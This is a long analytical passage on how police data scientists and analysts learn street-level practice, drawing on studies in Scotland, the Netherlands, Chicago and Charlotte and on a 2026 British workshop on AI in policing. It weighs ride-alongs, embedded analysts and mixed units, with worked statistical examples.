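The interviews in the Dutch and Chicago studies were mostly with people on one side. For *Beyond Use-Cases* (2024), Kearney, Hron and colleagues interviewed people on both sides within Police Scotland, a national force that replaced eight regional ones in 2013. Between July and September 2023, they talked to 40 employees, in groups and individually, and asked them to imagine data science meeting, exceeding or falling short of expectations over the next five to ten years.

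| Role | Number |
|---|---|
| Operational officers, who create data in daily police work or use it in investigations | 15 |
| Officers in desk jobs or embedded with data teams | 9 |
| Civilian employees, mostly analysts | 11 |
| Leaders, both officers and civilians | 5 |

The force's data strategy team recruited the participants, which probably explains why half of them worked with data. More than half came from the Glasgow area, and only one in six of the officers was a woman, half the share the researchers wanted. The researchers interviewed no members of the public, so they did not try to judge whether any use of data science was legitimate. Police Scotland could review the results before publication and asked for minor changes, which Kearney and colleagues say did not alter the findings. The force had an interest in softening criticism of its managers, so the criticism that remains deserves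 some weight.

Participants kept talking about how the organization worked, though the researchers had expected to hear about particular tools. Hardly anyone wanted crime forecasts or risk scores. Operational officers asked for simpler things, such as a single search across all the databases they now check separately.

One officer described a "mysterious calculator" that the force had used to decide how many officers each subdivision should have. Local police entered their figures and received a number, but nobody would show them how the calculator worked. The officer reported directly to the divisional commander, who didn't know either. The officer suspected that commanders would have fought the formula if they had understood it. That is only a guess, but people may assume such things when a method is secret. Officers interviewed elsewhere seldom complained of hidden methods, perhaps because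 they could ignore a forecast. They cannot ignore a staffing formula, because it affects how many colleagues are on duty to help them.

The officer said that the results made sense as figures but not "on the ground." Other participants pointed out that planning tools tend to miss the long distances and lack of backup in the countryside. For example, a city subdivision and a rural one might each get ten calls in a shift, with each call taking 30 minutes to handle. If officers drive for 10 minutes per call in the city and an hour per call in the countryside, the work takes 400 minutes in the city and 900 in the countryside. A formula that counted only calls would give both subdivisions the same number of officers.

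Another officer told the researchers about a national effort to collect forms as evidence for a case against a partner agency. One section was misleading, so officers were answering the wrong question. Staff had pointed this out several times, but nothing had changed. An analyst who received the completed forms might see no sign of a problem, and would learn of the mistake only by talking to someone who had filled one in.

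Some of the force's data staff had little chance to talk with frontline officers. A civilian employee said, "we don't work with the cops on the ground," and explained that requests came from senior managers thinking about strategy. The employee thought data science would be better suited to operational problems.

The best example of what the data left out was the work of an officer who used to visit Scotland's outer islands. A colleague said residents loved him because they knew him, could approach him and knew how he would deal with things. He was bad with computers and did not keep his logs up to date, and newer officers who relied on the new systems did not see the benefit of what he did. Nobody measured whether he prevented crime, and his popularity does not prove that he did. But an analyst comparing officers by their logs would have rated him poorly, whether or not he was good at his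 job.

Another officer had made some analysts spend a week in the officer's area. The officer said they were astonished by how much they had not known and took some of it back to their work. The account is second-hand and does not include what the analysts changed, but it is the only case in the study of data staff seeing the police work behind the records for themselves.

Officers also worried about who would answer for software errors in court. One said from experience that it was very difficult to hold developers accountable, so the blame would fall on the officers who used the tool or the bosses who approved it. Many of the Dutch data professionals felt less responsible because someone further along would make the final decision, a role the Scottish officers expected to have themselves.

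### Staff who translated forecasts for the police

The Dutch police tried to close this gap by assigning some staff to explain the forecasts. Waardenburg followed them for 31 months at a station in a large city, with 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva also published this part of the research as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

The translators were intelligence staff who had mostly searched databases at officers' request. Now they had to turn the forecast map into advice for the managers who assigned patrols. At first they copied out every prediction, which meant selecting 42 time slots a week for each of four kinds of crime. Managers found the lists too long and wanted to know the reasons behind them.

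The intelligence staff therefore asked the data scientists why particular squares lit up. The data scientists gave them a list of the model's variables but said that the reasoning was probably too complex for people to follow. Waardenburg accepts that this barrier was impassable. However, the model as the thesis describes it was a logistic regression, one of the easier kinds to take apart:

chance of a crime = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

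Each x is a fact about the square, such as the number of recent burglaries or the average house price, and each b is the weight the model learned for it. Anyone with the weights can compare a square with an average one, item by item. If recent burglaries add 1.2 to s and house prices add 0.3, the burglaries multiply the odds of another burglary by about 3.3 (e^1.2) and the house prices multiply them by about 1.35.

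One member of the intelligence staff had said that even the top three variables behind a prediction would help. Another explained that if a square was highlighted because of past burglaries, officers should patrol it, but if it was highlighted because the residents were rich, officers should advise them to improve their locks. Overlapping variables can make individual weights misleading, so the top three would not have proved what caused the crimes, but they would still have been more useful than a list of all 47. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence staff about twice a year, which may have been a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

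The intelligence staff and the data scientists could not settle even simple facts. When a member of the intelligence staff wrote that the system was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that the place was a parking area. A visit to the site would have settled the disagreement.

The intelligence staff had more success learning about police work. They sat down with officers over printed forecasts and asked about locks, parking and street lighting. They then cut the weekly list to five time slots and two places, and added details of the area and the names of possible suspects. Managers liked the shorter lists and invited the staff to their regular meetings.

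Marciniak mentions that the staff eventually largely stopped using the forecast. They had someone build a simple spreadsheet tool that sorted past crimes in ways they could check, and they based their advice on that and their own judgment. They did not tell the managers, who rarely asked where the advice came from. When burglaries fell by 47 percent in a year and the station won an award, managers gave the algorithm most of the credit. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have moved on to other crimes.

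It is not clear that the staff's version was better, because nobody tested whether their choices predicted crime better than the system's. They still used the forecast, but they removed burglary predictions for places with no burglaries in the previous week, which were probably the predictions most likely to surprise an officer. They also added suspects, which put back the information on individuals that the data scientists had left out to prevent profiling.

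### Three explanations for the gap

People in these studies disagree about why data work so often fails to help patrol officers. Some blame officers' lack of data skills. One Scottish leader said the data teams did not have "an intelligent customer," meaning officers could not say what data science might do for them. This is partly true. Experienced Scottish officers wanted their colleagues to learn where data comes from and where it goes, and a senior officer got better records of people with dementia by explaining that the details could help find them if they went missing. But the officers who reported the misleading form understood its data better than the people collecting it. The Dutch data professionals also complained that managers lacked technical knowledge, and training for patrol officers would not reach those managers.

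A second explanation is that data professionals do not know how policing works on the street. The evidence for this is stronger because it comes from the data professionals themselves as well as from officers. The Dutch interviewees lacked operational experience, the Chicago forecaster depended on one officer, and the Scottish analysts were surprised by what they saw in a week in the field.

The third explanation is that managers set the questions and consult neither group. It fits the staffing calculator and the Scottish employee whose requests all came from above. It fits the Dutch police less well, because managers there often had no clear question and the data professionals made one up. In both forces, patrol officers had little say in the question.

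Surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond these places. In the online survey behind *The Integration of Crime Analysis Into Law Enforcement Agencies*, crime analysts said that management was fairly supportive but that patrol officers' opinion of them was "middle of the road, at best." The analysts thought much better of the officers. *The integration of crime analysis into police patrol work*, which used a national survey of American police agencies, found that patrol made little routine use of crime analysis and that managers used it the most. One would expect this pattern if analysts mainly answer managers' questions.

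Commanders' enthusiasm for crime analysis does not seem to be enough to get officers to use it well. In *Evidence-Based Policing and the Stratified Integration of Crime Analysis in Police Agencies*, Smith, Santos and Santos used a 2008 survey of more than 1,000 American agencies and found no connection between patrol commanders' commitment to crime analysis and whether line officers used it appropriately. Commanders may have wanted analysis for their own decisions, analysts may have produced work that was no use on patrol, or officers may not have known how to use it. The survey cannot separate these possibilities, and its data is old. An international census of crime analysts may give a newer picture. It was still collecting responses in 2026, according to *Defining the Field*, an episode of the podcast Analyst Talk.

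The explanations matter because they lead to different remedies, and the case of the Scottish form suggests that some of these remedies will not work alone. Training officers in data would not have helped, because the officers had already found the error. Sending the analysts out for a week might have alerted them to it, but someone with the authority to change the form would still have had to listen.

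## Ways for data scientists to learn street-level practice

Officers in Milwaukee wanted analysts who knew something about people and police departments as well as computers. Analysts who spent a week in a Scottish officer's area were reportedly astonished by the experience. There are many ways to arrange this kind of learning, but evidence that the systems got better afterwards is harder to find.

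The best person for a data scientist to learn from depends on what they need to know. An incident must get through several steps to become a usable record, and different people understand each step.

| Chance that | Who knows most about it | How to learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Police learn of an incident | Residents, victims | Interviews, workshops, victim surveys |
| An officer attends | Call-takers, dispatchers | Shifts in the call center |
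| The officer writes it up | Patrol officers | Ride-alongs, reviews of past cases |
| The write-up ends in the right category | Supervisors, records staff | Time in the records unit |

### Ride-alongs and time with call-takers

On a ride-along, a data scientist can see encounters that leave no record and ask about them while the officer still remembers her reasons. "Why did you let him go?" tends to get a legal answer, as Bittner found, but "What would have made you write that one up?" is more likely to bring out the conditions the officer applies, such as an injury, a second call to the same address or a complainant who insists.

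A rider also sees how a situation looks before anyone knows how it will end. Innovate Government's *Back Row Seat* describes students who rode with the Boston Police Department's gang unit to learn about officers' daily work. On one shift an officer said he thought a man might have a gun, and the student in the back seat, Berkeley Brown, slid down out of sight. If such a man is stopped and turns out to be unarmed, the database may show a stop that found nothing, which an analyst could easily read as pointless. But a frightened passenger is badly placed to judge whether the officer had good grounds for suspicion.

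Riding along with officers for ten eight-hour shifts takes two weeks of a data scientist's working time. The department gives up less, because the officer keeps working, although a passenger in the back seat leaves less room for an arrested person. The bigger drawback is that the shifts may be a misleading sample. A gang unit faces far more danger than ordinary patrol does, and a department that chooses the host officers will probably choose ones it is proud of. A data scientist can reduce this risk by drawing shifts at random from the roster.

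Time in a call center is cheaper and safer, and a visitor can hear dozens of calls in a shift. She will learn how call-takers handle a caller who cannot explain why someone looks suspicious, and when dispatchers merge two calls into one. Records staff can show her which category they pick when a report is vague. For example, the data operator who chose "Theft" for unclear reports could have quickly explained that choice.

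A useful exercise is to follow individual incidents from the call to the data. The data scientist listens to 20 calls, writes down what she thinks happened, and looks for the matching rows a week later. She can then ask a specific person about each missing or surprising row. Washington's police department declined to make such comparisons routine, but a visiting analyst could make a few without a new policy.

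Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this makes a forecast or risk score more accurate or fairer. A department could test it by giving two groups of analysts the same data, sending one group out on patrol for two weeks, and having outsiders compare the resulting systems without knowing which group built which. But the test would need quite a few analysts, and most departments have only a handful.

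### An invented example of what ten shifts can show

Suppose a data scientist plans to forecast disorder from incident reports. She rides along for ten shifts and sees 60 encounters between officers and the public. She later finds that officers filed reports on 15 of them, or 25 percent. All figures in this example are invented.

The usual formula for a rough 95 percent range is

range = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

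where p is the share written up and n is the number of encounters. With p = 0.25 and n = 60, the range is 14 to 36 percent.

That calculation wrongly assumes that the 60 encounters were independent samples of police work in the department. She saw about six encounters on each shift, with one officer per shift, and an officer who dislikes paperwork will probably avoid it all evening. If every officer wrote up either everything or nothing, she would learn as much from the first encounter of each shift as from all six, and would effectively have ten observations.

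Statisticians describe this likeness with a number called the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if encounters with the same officer are no more alike than others and 1 if they always end the same way. With m encounters per officer, the effective number of observations is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Officers observed | ρ | Effective number of encounters | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
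| Any number | 0 | 60 | 14% to 36% |
| Ten, with 6 encounters each | 0.2 | 30 | 10% to 40% |
| Five, with 12 encounters each | 0.2 | 19 | 5% to 45% |
| Ten, with 6 encounters each | 0.5 | 17 | 5% to 45% |

Even these ranges are a little too narrow, because she would have to estimate ρ from very few officers. She would do better to spend each shift with a different officer than to return to one she gets on with.

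Her finding is firm enough for some purposes, because the top of the range is below half in every row of the table. Most encounters probably leave no report, and she should say so in the data dictionary, the document that explains what each field in a database means. For example, she could change the entry for a field named "incidents" from "number of incidents in the area" to "number of incidents that an officer wrote up; a zero does not mean that nothing happened". She should add the date and size of her sample so that later readers do not treat 25 percent as a constant.

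The finding is too weak to correct the figures, for instance by multiplying every count by four. If the true share is anywhere between 10 and 40 percent, each report could stand for as few as 2.5 encounters or as many as ten. The share also depends on which encounters are counted. If half of them were requests for directions and the like, officers had 30 occasions to write a report and wrote 15, a rate of 50 percent. She can separate out those requests only if she noted at the time what each encounter was about.

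The data scientist's notes may also change the label she uses. If she meant to predict disorder, but officers wrote 12 of the 15 reports after a complainant insisted, the model would learn where complainants insist on reports. Calls about disorder might be a better label because an officer's dislike of paperwork doesn't affect them, though they still depend on who is willing to phone the police.

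Whether she should build the forecast depends on whether officers in different districts write up different shares of their encounters, which she has not observed. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 25 and 15 percent, she would need about 250 independent encounters in each district. If encounters on the same shift are correlated (ρ = 0.2) and she sees six per shift, she would need about 500, or more than 80 shifts in each district. A data scientist is unlikely to have time for that before a deadline. She could reasonably advise the department not to forecast disorder from reports, and to start with car theft, which insured owners have a reason to report.

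### Analysts placed in Chicago police districts

A placement lasts months instead of days, and the data professional works while learning. The largest recent example with published results began in Chicago after homicides rose by almost 60 percent in 2016. The US Justice Department invited Sean Malinowski, then chief of staff of the Los Angeles police, to advise the city. He proposed that each of the most violent districts have a planning room, called a Strategic Decision Support Center, with a civilian crime analyst.

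The city had nobody qualified and could not hire quickly, so it asked the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research center, to lend its staff. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, describe the arrangement from the Crime Lab's side. Two Crime Lab analysts started in the Englewood and Garfield Park districts in February 2017, and others joined as more centers opened. By October 2018 the police had hired 13 analysts of their own. According to the Crime Lab's *The First Ten* (2023), centers were running in 20 of the city's 22 districts by early 2020, and the Crime Lab had moved on to training the analysts and automating parts of their work.

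The analysts summarized crime patterns for a daily briefing but did not recommend missions, which the district commander chose afterward. In one case, a commander who knew that stolen cars are often used in shootings asked whether there was a pattern in car thefts. The analyst looked beyond the district boundary and found that 18 cars had been stolen in the next district and that police had recovered all of them near a single intersection. The commander sent more patrols there, and officers arrested a man with a long record of car theft and a connection to an unsolved quadruple homicide.

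Kapustin and colleagues estimate that shootings in the first six districts fell by 32 percent in the first month, and by 21 percent over the first three months, compared with what would have happened without the centers. The effect had faded by six months, but over 11 months drug arrests rose by 58 percent and gun arrests by 19 percent.

These estimates depend on guessing what would otherwise have happened, which is difficult because the city put the first centers in its most violent districts. Those districts also had some of the largest increases in 2016, and sudden increases often reverse on their own. The researchers compared each district with a weighted mix of other parts of the city, choosing weights that accurately predicted the district's shootings before the center opened. They had few similar areas left to compare with the violent West Side.

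RAND, which had evaluated the Shreveport trial, also studied the centers, at the request of the Justice Department and the Chicago police. Kapustin and colleagues report that RAND found an 8.7 percent reduction in monthly shootings across 13 districts, with a larger drop in Englewood. They criticize RAND's method, a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in districts that got a center with the change in the others over the same period. The method can go wrong when districts get their centers at different times, because the early ones then serve as comparisons for the late ones.

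Suppose an early district's center cuts its shootings from 100 to 70 a year, but the effect then fades and shootings rise to 90. That same year, a late district opens its center and its shootings fall from 100 to 85. Because the late district fell by 15 while the early one rose by 20, comparing them suggests that the new center prevented 35 shootings, when it prevented 15. If the early district's benefit had grown instead, the comparison would have understated the new center's effect. RAND's estimate averages sound comparisons with some like this one, and it covers districts that joined in 2018 as well as the first six, so its smaller figure does not directly contradict the other estimate.

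Both studies suggest that the centers reduced shootings for a while, but neither separates the effect of the analysts from that of the gunshot detectors, better camera access, HunchLab forecasting software and officers' phones that the districts also got. Neither study measured what the analysts learned about patrol, or whether their work improved as they learned it. The analysts spent their time in the station with commanders, so they were better placed to learn what managers wanted to know than what officers left out of reports.

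The placements were inexpensive by police standards. Starting a center, including the technology, cost less than 3 percent of a district's share of the police budget.

### What embedded researchers can find out

The Crime Lab's staff were also embedded researchers, people who study an agency while working inside it. Working there gave them a research question that an outsider would probably have missed. While helping to run HunchLab, they learned that it picked partly at random which high-risk boxes to show officers on each shift. Commanders were supposed to have officers spend an extra 10 to 15 minutes in the nearest box between calls. The researchers could measure how closely each district followed this advice by comparing boxes that officers were shown with similar ones that they were not.

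Some districts followed the software's forecasts much more than others. A commander who ignored the boxes marked for patrol might have had a good reason, such as knowing that extra patrol did little good in those places. If so, additional patrol time should have done the least to reduce shootings in the districts that ignored the boxes. Kapustin and colleagues found no clear sign of this, though their estimates were noisy. Their study is one of the few direct tests of whether police who disregard a forecast have useful knowledge that the forecast doesn't reflect.

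Working inside a police department makes it harder for researchers to stay independent. Kapustin and colleagues evaluated a program that their own center had helped to deliver, and the city had paid some of the center's costs, which they say was the only time it accepted such funding. They respond by publishing their data, showing how the results change under other reasonable choices, and submitting the work to outside review. These steps help prevent biased calculations but do less to prevent bias in which questions researchers choose. Chicago Maroon's *UChicago Crime Lab* reports critics' objection that the centers concentrated on data supplied by the police, in two districts that had more complaints against officers than almost all the others. A researcher who attends the commander's briefing every morning will hear a lot about stolen cars but may hear little about complaints against officers.

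### Mixed units

In a mixed unit, officers and data professionals work side by side permanently. The Chicago centers became mixed units once the police hired their own analysts. Many American departments have something similar in a real-time crime center, where staff watch cameras and search databases. *Real-Time Crime Centers*, by CJTTEC, a US center that evaluates technology for criminal justice, explains that analysts in these centers support patrol officers during live calls, whereas a crime analysis unit generally starts work after the officer has finished the report.

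An analyst in a real-time center hears the officer ask for a name, hears that the brother has left and the mother wants no charges, and can check the next day whether a report exists. An analyst in a crime analysis unit sees only the report, if there is one. A department that rotated its model builders through the real-time center for a month would give them hundreds of chances to compare events with records, without putting anyone in a patrol car.

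Permanent units cost more than visits. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees, not counting leave. An analyst who is helping officers find a suspect also has little time to think about how the incident will appear in a database. Arietti (2023) notes in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* that few studies have evaluated how these centers affect crime control or investigations. Their value as places for analysts to learn has received even less attention.

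### Building a model with officers in Charlotte

Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, worked with data scientists on an early-warning system that gives risk scores to officers instead of residents. It flags officers who may have an "adverse event", such as using excessive force, getting hurt or receiving a complaint that the department upholds, so that supervisors can offer training or support beforehand.

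The Charlotte-Metcklenburg department already had such a system, built on simple thresholds such as three complaints in 180 days. According to NationSwell's *Can Big Data Prevent Unnecessary Police Shootings?*, it flagged 45 percent of the force for review. It also treated three uses of force on quiet day shifts the same as three on night shifts in a rough neighborhood, although the first record is more worrying, a flaw most patrol officers could have pointed out.

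In the summer of 2015, four fellows from a University of Chicago program spent 14 weeks on a policing project. *Using data science to confront policing challenges* (Mitchum, 2016) reports that they visited Charlotte, talked with the police department's leaders and rode along with officers. Officers taught them that some calls, such as domestic violence and suicide attempts, are more stressful than others. The project then used data from millions of calls to build a model that flags high-risk dispatches and recommends against sending an officer who has already handled several stressful calls that shift.

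This is a good way to use officers' practical knowledge. The officers suggested that stress from earlier calls affects later ones, and the team could check this against records that officers had never seen as a whole. If the data had shown no such link, the team could have gone back to the officers and asked why.

Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016) found in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* that a new model correctly flagged about 12 percent more officers than the old system and wrongly flagged about 32 percent fewer. If the old system had flagged 100 officers correctly and 500 wrongly, the new model would flag 112 correctly and 340 wrongly, so about one flag in four would be correct instead of one in six.

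The comparison used past records, and as of August 2016 nobody had tested the predictions in the field. The new model also had more data and a better method, so its improvement over the old one does not show how much the ride-alongs contributed. The team could have estimated part of the ride-alongs' contribution by training the model with and without the features that officers suggested, then comparing the two versions on the same later year. That test would miss other benefits, since the ride-alongs might also have led the team to drop a bad idea.

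Two of the paper's ten authors worked for the police department, one of them a captain. Joint authorship is an easy way to make sure that someone who knows the records reads the analysis before anyone relies on it. But the department's own staff may be slow to point out a problem with the label. A complaint counts as an adverse event only if the department upholds it, so officers whose supervisors rarely uphold complaints will look safe.

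### Reviewing cases and footage with the officer involved

The Los Angeles project that trains AI on footage of traffic stops relies on annotators who were not at the stops. A data scientist could also watch the recording of one case with the officer who was there, pausing at a decision to ask what he had noticed, what he expected to happen and what else he considered doing. Pausing there matters because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it.

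Asking officers to explain their decisions can recover much of what a report omits. An officer might explain that he asked a man to step away from a doorway because he could not see the man's hands, or that he wrote no report because the complainant's sister had agreed to stay the night. The data scientist can then look for traces of those reasons in the database. If she finds none, a model trained on the database cannot take them into account, however much data it has.

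A data scientist can also test the officer's judgment by showing the paused recording to four other officers separately and asking what they would do. If all four choose the same response for the same reason, the decision probably reflects shared craft. If they split evenly, it may reflect the officer's habits, and a model trained on his records would learn those habits. Even when the officers agree, the response may be wrong, because officers who trained together can share a mistake.

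The method has problems that ride-alongs do not. An officer's remarks about a real case could matter in a complaint or a trial, so departments would need to decide beforehand who may see the notes. Cases still before a court are best avoided. Officers may also see the sessions as disguised discipline. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly et al., 2026) describes a 2026 British workshop where participants who discussed software that reviews footage for misconduct thought officers would cooperate more if it also identified good behavior. They also noted that officers who behave badly may choose when to record, so a data scientist who picks cases from the footage could miss the worst ones.

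It is an open question whether reviewing cases with officers has ever improved a police model. An analyst could easily start to find out by writing down what she believes each data field means, reviewing 20 cases with the officers involved, and counting how many of her definitions she had to change.

### Courses and professional standards

Courses reach more people than placements do. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance supports a national network of crime analysts, and in the fall of 2019 it held a two-day training meeting on violence reduction at the Crime Lab in Chicago. Markovic and Greene describe the network as "built for crime analysts, by crime analysts". Analysts can share techniques well this way, but those who have never been on patrol cannot teach one another what happens there. Piza and Feng point out that crime analysis units typically do not do research that could show whether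 a police practice works, so most are also poorly equipped to find out whether their own training worked.

The most recent standards in this area come from Britain, where in 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council published an AI Playbook for Policing and, with the research project PROBabLE Futures, a checklist for responsible use. Jorgensen and colleagues report that the playbook advises forces to map which groups a tool could affect differently and to check its results for racial disparities. It gives little guidance on how to do this, and forces rarely carry out such evaluations or publish them.

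In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green gives reason to doubt that a code of conduct, such as Fest and colleagues suggested for the Dutch police, would change much. Codes for data scientists rarely include any means of enforcement, and in a small experiment, showing software engineers the main code of ethics in computing had no effect on their behavior. Green also objects that such codes leave open which effects on society are desirable. That small experiment is weak evidence against all codes, though, and a code that required something specific might do better. For example, a manager can check whether data scientists spent two shifts on patrol before building a model from patrol records, but not whether they "considered the social context."

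### What can go wrong

Data scientists who spend long hours with officers may come to see events as officers do. This is partly the purpose, but it becomes a problem when they stop checking what officers tell them. A shared fright like the one in Boston creates loyalty, and so does wanting to be invited back.

A data scientist can partly protect herself by writing down before each visit what would change her mind, riding with officers who disagree with one another, and having a colleague who stays in the office question her conclusions. If she returns with a justification for every odd pattern in the data, the colleague should ask which of those justifications she tested.

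The department might also turn what she learns into a target. In Englewood, the commander encouraged officers to report friendly contacts with the public, such as checking on shopkeepers or elderly residents, and the number of reports rose sharply. Kapustin and colleagues could not tell whether officers were having more of these conversations or only recording more of them. The same could happen to a new box on the incident form for "reason no report was taken". Officers might fill it in honestly at first, but if supervisors began to compare them by how often they ticked "complainant declined", they would soon give the answers supervisors wanted to see. Notes from ride-alongs are safer if they contain no names and never reach the officers' supervisors.

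These methods also use time that officers could spend answering calls. Two-hour reviews with 20 officers take 40 hours, or five patrol shifts, before development begins. In a district where callers are already waiting, they will wait longer. A department can reduce the patrol time lost by holding sessions while officers wait at court or when shifts overlap, and by using one session for several projects. It should also consider whether the planned system is worth five shifts.

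### Whether police should be the only teachers

Critics object that these methods teach data scientists the police view of the street as if it were street-level practice itself. Officers know why they didn't write a report, but they may not know why a resident never called. They may also sincerely see their actions as sensible caution when residents experience them as harassment. A data scientist who learns only from officers could keep the bias she started with and add detail to it.

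The 2026 British workshop offers some evidence on what other people add. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 people for a day: 15 from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. About half of them belonged to ethnic minorities. Small mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI in policing, with a focus on racial bias, and rated each one as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. The table shows the ratings for five of the uses and omits groups that gave no rating.

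| Use of AI | Groups rating it medium | Groups rating it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping crime hotspots | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will be a victim | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 4 |

Jorgensen and colleagues count three uses as rejected outright, but only predicting reoffending got the same verdict from every group that rated it. Participants objected to the idea itself, and some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. They accepted the idea of hotspot maps but objected to the data and the purpose, because they did not think that arrests measured harm or that more arrests were a worthy goal. A data scientist who had only ridden along with officers might have learned how to clean the arrest data but not heard this objection to using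 it as the target.

Participants sometimes drew on experience that police records do not contain. They warned that people tend to see Black women as less vulnerable, which would distort any model trained on past judgments of who needed protection. They also worried that software transcribing victims' statements would misunderstand some speakers, and that these errors would harm minority communities most.

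The workshop also showed how easily one side can dominate a discussion. Many of the police participants knew no more about AI than the community representatives did, but they needed less encouragement to speak. The organizers mixed the groups again after lunch and urged quieter people to join in. A data scientist who invites two residents to a room full of officers will probably hear mainly from the officers.

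The results have clear limits. The organizers recruited mainly through a national police plan on race, so the community representatives were all already willing to work with the police. Every group discussed the uses in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the later ratings. One of the researchers had a paid contract with London's police. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as public support for any technology would be a misuse of it. The workshop did not build or change a system, so it gives evidence of what a mixed group notices but not of whether the group's input improves the tools.

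The people whom data scientists consult may disagree about what a finding means. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people in the Chicago area about a crime-prediction algorithm that no police department had deployed. Its developers had found signs of biased enforcement. Arrests rose with crime in wealthier areas, but fell in poorer areas without a matching fall in crime. The developers suggested moving patrols to where need was greatest. Some people with experience of the justice system took the same finding as a reason to reject such tools and spend the money on repairing communities, while some officials took it as support for what they were already doing. Only 18 of the 62 people the researchers approached took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

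The best reply to the critics is that officers and residents know about different steps in how a crime record is made. An officer can explain why she settled a quarrel without a report, but she cannot say how many quarrels nobody phoned about. The neighbors may have a good idea. Residents usually do not see what else the officer had to deal with that night, or know what she knew about the person she let go. This is a reason to ask both groups, and to ask them about different things.

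When officers call a corner violent and residents say the police invented its reputation, a data scientist can look for a source that neither group controls instead of assuming the truth lies halfway between them. Jorgensen and colleagues note that police, hospital and ambulance data together can identify places where violence persists. Ambulance crews record an injury whether or not an officer thought it worth reporting, but they miss injured people who didn't call for help.
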